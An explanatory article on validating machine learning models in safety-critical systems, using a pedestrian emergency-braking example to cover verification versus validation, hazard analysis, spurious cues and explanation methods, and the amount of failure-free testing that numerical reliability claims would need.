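# Validating machine learning models in safety-critical systems: qualitative and quantitative evidence, and what attention weights add

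## What does it mean to validate a machine learning model?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Aircraft, cars, nuclear reactors and radiotherapy machines are examples. Some of these systems are very dependable. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study, cites an industry figure that a person who boarded a commercial jet every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Still, no system is perfectly safe. Safety in this field means that risk, a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, stays below the level that society tolerates for that use.

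Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Validating such a model means checking that it is fit for its intended use. This definition is hard to apply because the model has learned its task from examples.

For example, a car with automatic emergency braking might have a forward-facing camera that sends images to a pedestrian detector several times a second. The detector is a model that outputs the position of any person in view. In this example it is a transformer, which divides each image into small patches, called tokens, and lets each position in the sequence of patches draw information from the others. Attention weights determine how much each position draws from each of the others, and some engineers read them as a clue to what the model relied on. If a person is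 in the car's path and a collision is close, a braking function applies the brakes.

This car is invented, but it resembles SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides the complete safety documentation for the machine learning part of SMIRK. SMIRK's detector is YOLOv5, a widely used model that is not a transformer. The engineering problem is otherwise much the same, and SMIRK's requirements are publicly available.

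### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the builders followed the specification, while validation means checking that what they built serves its purpose or, as the National Academies put it, that they built the right system.

SMIRK's braking threshold shows the difference between verification and validation. The system considers braking only when its radar puts a collision less than four seconds away. A tester can verify that the software acts at four seconds by feeding in positions and speeds. Validation means checking whether four seconds is the right figure. A program with a half-second threshold could pass verification and still hit people because it braked too late. Borg and colleagues took the four-second figure from an earlier research system and then checked it against braking distances at different speeds.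 At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which leaves room to stop.

Engineers traditionally organise this work using the V-model. They go down the left arm of the V from requirements to increasingly detailed designs, build the components at the bottom, and come up the right arm testing those components, and the system they form, against the specifications on the left. The V-model therefore requires a specification to test against.

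ISO 21448, a car-industry standard, distinguishes verification from validation slightly differently. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. Borg and colleagues describe verification under the standard as covering the hazardous scenarios developers already know about, and validation as searching for unknown ones and then estimating how likely the remaining ones are to occur. For a learned model, this search is much harder than verifying the known scenarios.

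### The other meaning of "validation"

Machine learning developers use the word "validation" in a different sense. They usually divide their data into three sets. The algorithm fits the model to the training set. The developers then use the validation set to choose between candidate versions, such as a larger and a smaller network. They keep the test set out of both steps so that they can use it to estimate how the finished model performs on new examples.

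The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls the middle portion "tuning data". Its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* explains that the agency avoids "validation" here because its regulations already give the word a specific meaning. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA has asked manufacturers to do the same in their submissions and to keep "validation" for confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, instead defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings. A company that sells the same device in the US and the EU therefore has to use the word in both senses.

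Confusing the two senses of "validation" can do damage, because a model's score on a validation set tends to overstate its performance. The developers chose the model for scoring well on those images. Suppose twenty candidate detectors each truly find 93 percent of pedestrians, and the developers score each on 1,000 images. If the errors are independent, luck alone will lift the best score to about 94.5 percent. Anyone who reads "validated at 94.5 percent" in the safety engineer's sense mistakes a score inflated by selection for evidence that the detector is fit for use.

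### The missing specification

In conventional engineering, every component has a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that a learned component has a set of training examples instead. For example, engineers could not write a rule for recognizing pedestrians, so they collect images, have people draw a box around each pedestrian, and use an algorithm to fit the model to these labeled images.

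The examples cover very few of the images a camera can produce. SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels, and with ordinary colour coding the number of possible images has about 2.6 million digits. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians. Nearly all the possible images are noise that no road will ever produce, but the realistic ones still far outnumber any dataset, and the National Academies conclude that a specification by example will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. This is plausible for a pedestrian 35 metres away when the data contain pedestrians at 30 and 40 metres, but it is much less clear what lies between a man in a suit and a child under an umbrella.

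Umbrellas have troubled engineers for some time. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, used pedestrians with bags and umbrellas as their example of a function that nobody can define without ambiguity. The three, all at the car-parts maker DENSO, went through SQuARE, an established standard for software quality, to see which of its measures still work for learned models. Most do. Of 1,464 combinations of a countable item in the standard with a known weakness of machine learning, only 20 caused trouble. But the 20 included some very basic ones. The standard measures functional correctness as

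1 − A/B,

where A is the number of functions that are incorrect and B the number of functions considered. Is "detect a pedestrian" one function, or is "detect a pedestrian with an umbrella" another? B has no definite value. Nor does A, since a slight change to the image can flip the model's output from right to wrong.

They propose writing specifications for the data, with the test data serving as the requirements and the training data as the design. In their example, the test images are 40 percent fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. Each condition has its own performance target, and the model must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians by day but 85 percent at night. These specifications give testers something to check against and make checking the data a separate task from checking the model. However, somebody still has to decide which conditions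 to include and may miss some, as this example omits umbrellas.

Repairs are awkward for the same reason. In conventional software, an engineer can often correct one rule and leave the rest alone. A developer who wants better results on umbrellas has to retrain the model, and Kuwajima and colleagues point out that a small change followed by retraining changes the whole model. Evidence about the old version therefore does not automatically carry over to the new one.

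### Fit for which use?

No system works everywhere, so developers state the conditions in which theirs may operate, called the operational design domain. In SMIRK's domain, the car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the domain this small so they could finish the safety argument.

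A person under an umbrella in the rain is therefore outside SMIRK's domain, and failing to detect that person would not refute any claim about SMIRK's performance inside it. On a real road, the failure could still kill the person, so a system in use needs a way to detect that it has left its domain. The National Academies note that this detection may itself depend on error-prone learned components.

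A safety case brings all this together in one document. Schwalbe (2023), in slides from the car-parts supplier Continental, uses a 1998 definition of a safety case as a written collection of evidence that shows, by sound and persuasive argument, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A case made for one environment therefore does not transfer to another. Even for an empty, sunny road, SMIRK's safety case required 34 separate items of documentation and evidence, including safety requirements, data, test logs and the model itself.

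### The model, the braking function and the car

A claim of fitness also has to be about something specific. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, uses separate terms for the whole device, the function that uses AI, and the model, which is only the mathematical construct inside that function. In the car example, these correspond to the car, the braking function and the pedestrian detector.

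SMIRK's braking function starts when the radar detects an object and the software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

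The detector can therefore miss a person in one image without the braking function failing, because SMIRK processes ten images a second and may find the person in the next. How much this helps depends on whether the misses are independent. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone five times in a row would be 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000. But an umbrella that hides a person's outline in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the detector misses the same 7 percent of people every time, and the braking function fails for all of them. The error rate per image is the same in both cases, so Borg and colleagues added a requirement that, in 99 percent of five-image sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

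The function can also fail when the detector is right, either because the second model rejects the detection as unfamiliar or because the radar never picked up the person.

The risk from a system failure depends partly on whether the driver can correct it. When the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, so Borg and colleagues rated this hazard as very severe but highly controllable. When the car brakes hard for a traffic cone, which they call ghost braking, the driver can do almost nothing, so they rated that hazard as severe, possibly fatal, and barely controllable. Even when the braking function works exactly as its designers intended, the car can be hit from behind if it stops for a real pedestrian and the lorry following it does not. SMIRK's tests provide no evidence about this case because its domain contains no lorries.

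The National Academies compare the 5 percent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards call for in critical subsystems. They call the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison can mislead because the first figure counts wrong labels per photograph and the second counts failures of a subsystem. A well-designed function can be far more reliable than the model inside it, or no more reliable if the model's errors persist from image to image. The committee concludes that engineers should design the system assuming that its perception will be imperfect.

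### Qualitative and quantitative claims

Validating a machine learning model requires qualitative or quantitative evidence, depending on the claim. Qualitative validation means judging by inspection, argument and chosen cases whether a model behaves acceptably and for acceptable reasons, without estimating a failure rate. It can support the claim that a detector handles a pedestrian with an umbrella. Quantitative validation supports a numerical claim about how often a model or system fails in use, with a stated confidence. An example is the claim that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million encounters. Schwalbe lists both qualitative and probabilistic arguments as legitimate parts of a safety case.

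Unlike the umbrella claim, the claim about a million encounters requires someone to define an encounter, decide what counts as a miss, and know the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The profile matters because a detector that is weak at night will fail more often in a car driven mostly at night. Kuwajima and colleagues' table of fine and rainy days and nights is a very small operational profile.

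Quantitative validation requires more than a number. The FDA sensibly classes accuracy and sensitivity as quantitative performance measures and heatmap inspection as a qualitative one. But an accuracy of 93 percent on a test set describes only that test set. It supports a claim about performance on the road only if someone can argue that the images represent the road and can state how much uncertainty remains. Qualitative evidence can be decisive without any statistics. If the detector fails on a clear image of a person with an umbrella, that failure immediately casts serious doubt on the claim that it can detect people with umbrellas.

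Qualitative and quantitative evidence form a spectrum. An engineer who looks through a handful of awkward images is near the qualitative end. SMIRK's simulated scenarios are further along because they systematically test each of eight human figures in 616 combinations of speed, direction and starting position. Anyone can count the failures, but the count is not a failure rate in use, because real pedestrians don't cross the road at seven evenly spaced angles equally often. The quantitative end is a failure rate per encounter, with a confidence bound, under a measured profile of use. SMIRK's requirements also fall at different points on the spectrum. The 7 percent limit on missed pedestrians appears in the same document as a requirement to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", for which Borg and colleagues set no percentage.

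## What can qualitative validation show?

A single failed test can show that SMIRK does not meet its requirement to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". Missing one child in a clear image from inside the operational design domain would be enough. Detecting a thousand children would not prove that SMIRK meets the requirement, because it might still miss a child in a costume. Qualitative validation is feasible because engineers need only one valid counterexample to refute a claim, and they don't have to know how often such cases occur on the road.

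A single counterexample refutes a claim only if the claim allows no exceptions. SMIRK's limit allows it to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians, so one miss does not show that it exceeds the limit. Someone also has to check that the counterexample is valid. If SMIRK misses a child in simulation, for example, they need to confirm that the child was in view and that the simulator drew the child realistically.

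Experts can also refute a claim about why a model gives an answer. A model may reach the right answer through a false cue, a feature that accompanies the answer in the data but has no real connection with it. For example, a radiologist can tell without statistics that a hospital's label on an X-ray is not a sign of pneumonia.

### Listing the hazards

Hazard analysis starts from a possible harm and works back to its causes. The National Academies treat estimating each hazard's likelihood as a separate, later step, so the analysis can begin without probabilities.

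Analysts often use guide words to prompt their thinking. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which concerns robot arms that hold patients in position for breast X-rays, uses five. Applied to the pedestrian detector, they might give:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No box around a person in the car's path | The car does not brake |
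| Commission | A box around a traffic cone | The car brakes for nothing and the driver behind hits it |
| Early | A box around someone still waiting on the pavement | The car brakes for a person who would have stayed there |
| Late | A box only after several missed images | The car brakes too late to stop |
| Value | A box one metre to the side of the person | The software treats the path as clear |

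For each deviation, the analysts record possible causes, effects and existing protections, and recommend a change where the protections are inadequate. The two hazards from SMIRK's workshop, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, correspond to omission and commission respectively.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding possible accidents in which every component works as designed. Analysts draw the system as controllers that act on a process and receive feedback. For each action, they ask what happens if a controller omits it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, stops it too soon, or continues it too long. In the car, the driver is a controller too. A driver who has come to rely on automatic braking may brake later than before, and testing the detector alone would not reveal that.

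This work can take little effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged in hindsight that finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

A systematic method does not guarantee a complete list of hazards. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* acknowledges that the result depends on how creatively the analysts apply the guide words. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), AI models from five vendors carried out standard STPA, and their thoroughness varied more than threefold. Another analysis in that paper linked all 156 possible unsafe actions to a hazard and a safety constraint, but the software created a constraint for each action automatically. A full table of this kind shows that every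 listed action has been linked, but it can't show that the analysts thought of every hazard.

SMIRK's requirements at first left out pedestrians' size and appearance. Borg and colleagues added these only after a formal inspection, in which reviewers read the requirements separately and then compared findings. The team also limited the detector to upright people, so SMIRK is not designed to detect someone who has fallen in the road.

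After the inspection, they used capture-recapture to estimate how many problems remained unfound. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 problems and another finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second reviewer has found 40 percent of the first reviewer's problems. If the second reviewer also found 40 percent of all problems, the total is 8/0.4 = 20. Together the two have found 14, so about 6 remain. The calculation assumes that the reviewers find problems independently. Reviewers with the same training tend to find the same problems, which makes the estimate too low. If neither reviewer thinks of umbrellas, the overlap between their lists does not reveal the omission.

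The list also goes out of date. The National Academies point out that a system on open roads will meet new kinds of objects and vehicles even inside its operational design domain.

### From a hazard to a scenario

The next step is to turn each hazard into scenarios that make it likely to occur. For a missed pedestrian, engineers ask what could make a person hard to detect, such as an umbrella covering the head and shoulders or a dark coat against a dark hedge. They should include rare situations that could kill someone. For each scenario, they choose the distance and speed at which a late detection would do the most harm, and write down what counts as a pass before running the test.

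SMIRK's scenarios came mostly from a grid of speeds, angles and distances. A grid covers ordinary cases evenly but includes only the variations its designers chose. To test for ghost braking, Borg and colleagues generated 100 scenarios with boxes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders. These shapes make the test fairly easy, since a statue or a life-size poster of a person seems more likely to be mistaken for a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues regard the grid as a starting point and suggest adding search algorithms, which other researchers have used to look for collisions in simulation.

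### Reviewing failures and changing one feature

When the detector fails, engineers examine the image and compare it with other failures. Suppose six of nine missed pedestrians were carrying umbrellas. The umbrellas may have caused the misses, but so may the rain. To find out which, the engineers rerun each scene with the same person, path and light, first without the umbrella and then with the umbrella but without the rain. If the detector finds the person only when the umbrella is gone, the umbrella caused the miss in that scene.

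A simulator makes such changes easy. With real images, researchers have to edit the picture and may change more than they intended. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then ran four existing diagnostic models on the originals and the edited versions. Adding a single disease also raised the predicted probability of the others. Even in the model least prone to this, an added lung mass raised these predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points, depending on the finding. The models seem to have treated signs of one disease as evidence of others.

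But the generator also tended to enlarge the heart. An enlarged heart appeared in at least 35 percent of the images for every other disease, so some of the predictions counted as wrong may have been correct. Two radiology readers judged 93 percent of the edited images realistic, though they saw no real ones for comparison. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits may contain changes no human reader can see.

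Controlled changes to an image can still reveal reliance on a false cue that test accuracy misses. If nearly everyone with an umbrella in both the training and test images is a pedestrian on a crossing, a detector that relies on the crossing will score well on both. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) makes the point for medical images that editing the suspect feature exposes the false cue even when the test set has the same bias as the training set. However, someone must first suspect the feature.

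### Snow and metal tokens

Two older studies are the standard examples of inspection exposing a model's reliance on a false cue. In one, *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled an animal a wolf whenever the background was snowy or light.

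"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students then saw the same images with explanations from LIME, a method that hides parts of an image, records how the output changes and highlights the parts that mattered most. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue.

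The students looked at the same images twice, and no comparison group did so without explanations, so LIME may not account for the whole result. The experiment also did not include a reliable classifier, so it is unclear whether explanations would have reduced trust in one too. The result does show that trained people can recognise a wrong reason when a picture makes it visible.

In the second study, nobody planted the cue. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays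 from Indiana.

About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital from the image for 99.95 percent of NIH X-rays and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. But covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

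One network's ability to recognise the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia model used this information, so Zech and colleagues tested that by changing the training data. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on X-rays from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a cue.

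A network could also distinguish images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers understood why only when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

Researchers have since automated part of this work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a search of a vision transformer's internal features that found graffiti serving as a cue for freight cars and bird feeders as a cue for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had reported. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), an automated search clearly identified three of the four planted sounds that classifiers had learned to rely on, with no false positives. Delzer and Bender (2026), in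 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had less success with an established tool that groups similar heatmaps. The tool performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the false cue.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Snow is an easy cue to see and name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the reviewer has no particular cue in mind. They trained image classifiers with one of three planted cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on its cue, they added the cue to images from other classes and measured how often the model switched its answer to the cue's class. They counted a model as faulty if it switched more than 85 percent of the time,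 and as sound if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every cue.

They then tried heatmaps, scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, and rankings of the training images that had most influenced an output. When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heatmaps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for sound models that did not use it. Heatmaps and concept scores did poorly at revealing the blur even when the researchers knew it was there. When the researchers did not explicitly test for the cue, none of the methods conclusively revealed it.

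Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some had received a warning about possible false cues. The median ratings were:

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
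|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. The results favor explanations slightly more than the paper's conclusion suggests, since participants without a warning lowered their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 when they saw heatmaps or concept scores. But a rating of 3 is noncommittal, and a safety review needs someone who will stop the release.

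*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to score different types of explanation on unknown cues and concludes, more hopefully, that some may be effective. A good score can show that an explanation contains information about the cue, but only a study with people can show whether reviewers would notice it.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) studied a related question on a much larger scale. They trained two models on NIH chest X-rays and collected 303,768 decisions from each model across the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the diseases the models reported were false alarms, depending on the model and site. A sensible explanation should concentrate on the chest, so they measured how strongly each heatmap did this and checked whether the measure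 separated correct reports from false alarms.

At the NIH, heatmap concentration hardly distinguished wrong reports from correct ones. It scored 0.484 for one model and 0.524 for the other, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' own confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based check set up at the NIH never improved the score by more than 0.011 at any site. Chapagai and colleagues tested only this one property of heatmaps and had no radiologists read them, so a specialist might notice something subtler. Still, they found that wrong reports "were usually as anatomically plausible as correct ones", which suggests that errors would be hard to catch by eye.

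Human experts cannot see some of the cues that models can use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image even though human experts could not see the signal.

### Arguing against one's own case

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reflects what actually determined the model's output. Reviewers can judge plausibility directly, so they easily mistake it for faithfulness. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts how researchers judged early heatmap methods by eye. Later tests showed that many of them produced sensible-looking maps even for networks trained on random labels. Reviewers find a heatmap that outlines a pedestrian appealing because they would have looked there too, whether the map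 comes from attention weights or another method.

Examples can mislead in a similar way. A supplier who presents 20 clips of detected umbrella carriers may have made only those 20 or picked them from 200. One remedy is to fix the rule for choosing examples before seeing the results. Chapagai and colleagues illustrated a correct report with the one whose heatmap score was closest to the median, instead of the prettiest one. A safety reviewer should also ask to see the worst examples.

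The written argument in a safety case makes such choices easier to challenge. For example, engineers might claim that the detector finds people with umbrellas and cite 40 passed scenarios with umbrellas of different sizes. A critic could reply that every umbrella was black, or that nobody tilted one into the wind. The engineers must then run more scenarios, narrow the claim to the umbrellas they tested, or record the gap.

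Without a critic, the document is vulnerable to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A team that sets out to show its system is safe will naturally collect passed tests and may dismiss a failed one as unrealistic. SMIRK's inspection reviewers came from the organisations behind the project. They found missing requirements, so insiders can be useful critics, but they are less likely than outsiders to question assumptions the whole project shares.

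It helps to assign someone to prove the argument wrong. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) similarly calls for tests that could falsify explanations of medical models. If an engineer thinks the detector relies on a person's outline, changing the pattern on the person's coat should not affect the detection. If the detection disappears, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

### Why passed cases give no failure rate

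Suppose engineers divide all encounters with pedestrians into kinds, such as adults in daylight or children with umbrellas. Let p be the share of encounters that are of a given kind and f the chance that the detector misses a person in an encounter of that kind. The overall failure rate is

p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

with one term for every kind of encounter. The shares make up the operational profile, which hazard-directed testing ignores on purpose so that it can concentrate on rare and dangerous cases. A passed scenario says something about one f, though not much, because a detector that misses 30 percent of children with umbrellas will still pass a single such test 70 percent of the time. The kinds that nobody thought of have no tests at all.

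Two detectors could therefore pass every scenario on the list and still have very different failure rates in use. If one detector misses everyone in a wheelchair, and wheelchair users make up one in 1,000 encounters, its failure rate is at least one in 1,000. The other might fail once in a million encounters. The tests would not distinguish them if the list included no wheelchair users. Adding more hand-picked scenarios might expose the difference, but measuring it requires a very large number of encounters sampled in proportion to real use.

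## How much testing would a numerical safety claim need?

The number of encounters engineers have to sample depends on the failure rate they want to claim and how confident they want to be. A test in which the detector never fails is the simplest case to calculate. It also gives the minimum number of encounters, because any failure would mean that more are needed to support the same claim.

### The zero-failure rule

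Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, meaning that a miss in one does not change the chance of a miss in another. The detector passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run without a miss is very unlikely.

Engineers who want to claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below p therefore run enough tests that a detector with a miss rate of p would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. For any confidence level c, they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − c and take logarithms:

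n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the number of tests needed for 95 percent confidence is about 3/p, and for 99 percent it is about 4.6/p.

| Claimed failure probability per test | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 (SMIRK's limit for missed pedestrians) | 42 | 64 |
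| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

By the same rule, a detector that finds the pedestrian in all of 10,000 test images could still have a miss rate as high as 3/10,000, or 0.0003. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the detector could miss the pedestrian in about 11 images for every hour that one is in view.

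A detector that meets the claimed limit may still fail the test. If its true miss rate is a tenth of that limit, it has about a 74 percent chance of completing 3/p tests without a miss. Engineers can plan for this by allowing one miss, which raises the requirement to about 4.7/p tests, but they must decide this before testing starts. If they instead repeat the test until a run has no misses, the result no longer supports the claim with 95 percent confidence.

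### What counts as one test?

At ten images a second, 10,000 images are less than 17 minutes of video, and neighbouring images are nearly identical. Suppose they show 200 people in 50 images each, and the detector finds each person either in all 50 images or in none. The engineers have then run 200 independent tests, which support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1.5 percent of people. Counting each image as a separate test would make the result look 50 times stronger than it is.

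Some statisticians have tried to avoid assuming that tests are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites two papers, from 2023 and 2024, on assessing software from tests that may be correlated. For a pedestrian detector, the simplest precaution is to count people or encounters instead of images.

The rule depends on other assumptions too. Ashmore (2014) points out in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that the test cases must match the operational profile, the test hardware must behave like the real hardware, and testers need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For pedestrian detection, the last condition usually means that someone has to label every person in every image. If the labeller and the detector both miss the same person, the test wrongly records a pass.

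### One failure in a billion flights

Civil aviation has much stricter targets than SMIRK. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that makes this requirement seem less extreme. Even at that rate for a single system, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

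Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test for a similar target. The two NASA researchers considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, which gives it an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. If engineers run several copies at once, they can divide the expected wait for the first failure by the number of copies:

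| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that few projects can afford more than ten copies of such a system. The figures also understate the testing time needed, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the zero-failure rule, a claim at 95 percent confidence would require testing ten copies for about 342,000 years. These calculations assume a constant failure rate. If the rate changed during a flight, engineers would have to estimate it separately for each stage, which would take even longer.

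### Extrapolating from repairs

Reliability growth models are meant to save testing time by using the history of repairs. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault and start again. Failures usually become rarer, so testers fit a curve to the trend and extrapolate it to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated this kind of trend using data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 at the first bug to 0.0008 at the sixth. A program that handles ten inputs a second would need to bring that probability down to about 3 in 10¹⁵ to meet the aviation target. If the trend continued perfectly, testers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd alone would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the average wait for the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

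Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) discusses data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these faults takes a very long time and barely improves the program.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the program's earlier history contains no information about that fault. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the last repair. This advice applies even more strongly to a retrained detector.

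Growth models are more useful for frequent events. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied several of them to 528 occasions when control of a Waymo test car passed to the human driver. The best models estimated the median distance to the next such event at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such estimates help a company plan its road tests, but Zhao and colleagues reject these models for deciding whether a car meets a very low limit on serious failures.

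### How many miles without a death?

The best-known calculation for cars comes from the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate would require 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

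This would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more informative claims, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths. All the figures are for 95 percent confidence:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
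| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The fleet of 100 cars would take about 500 years to demonstrate that improvement for deaths. Smaller improvements take more driving to demonstrate, and one of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

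These calculations treat every mile as equally dangerous and independent of every other mile. They also count deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Kalra and Paddock call the results optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as fixed and known. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end.

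They conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. The table supports this for deaths. The conclusion is less clear for injuries, because their fleet could drive 3.9 million miles in only two months, though that distance would be enough only if the cars injured nobody.

### Starting from a belief

The zero-failure rule leaves out what engineers knew before the test, which seems wasteful if they have good reasons to think a car is safe. Bayesian inference lets them include that knowledge. They begin with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results.

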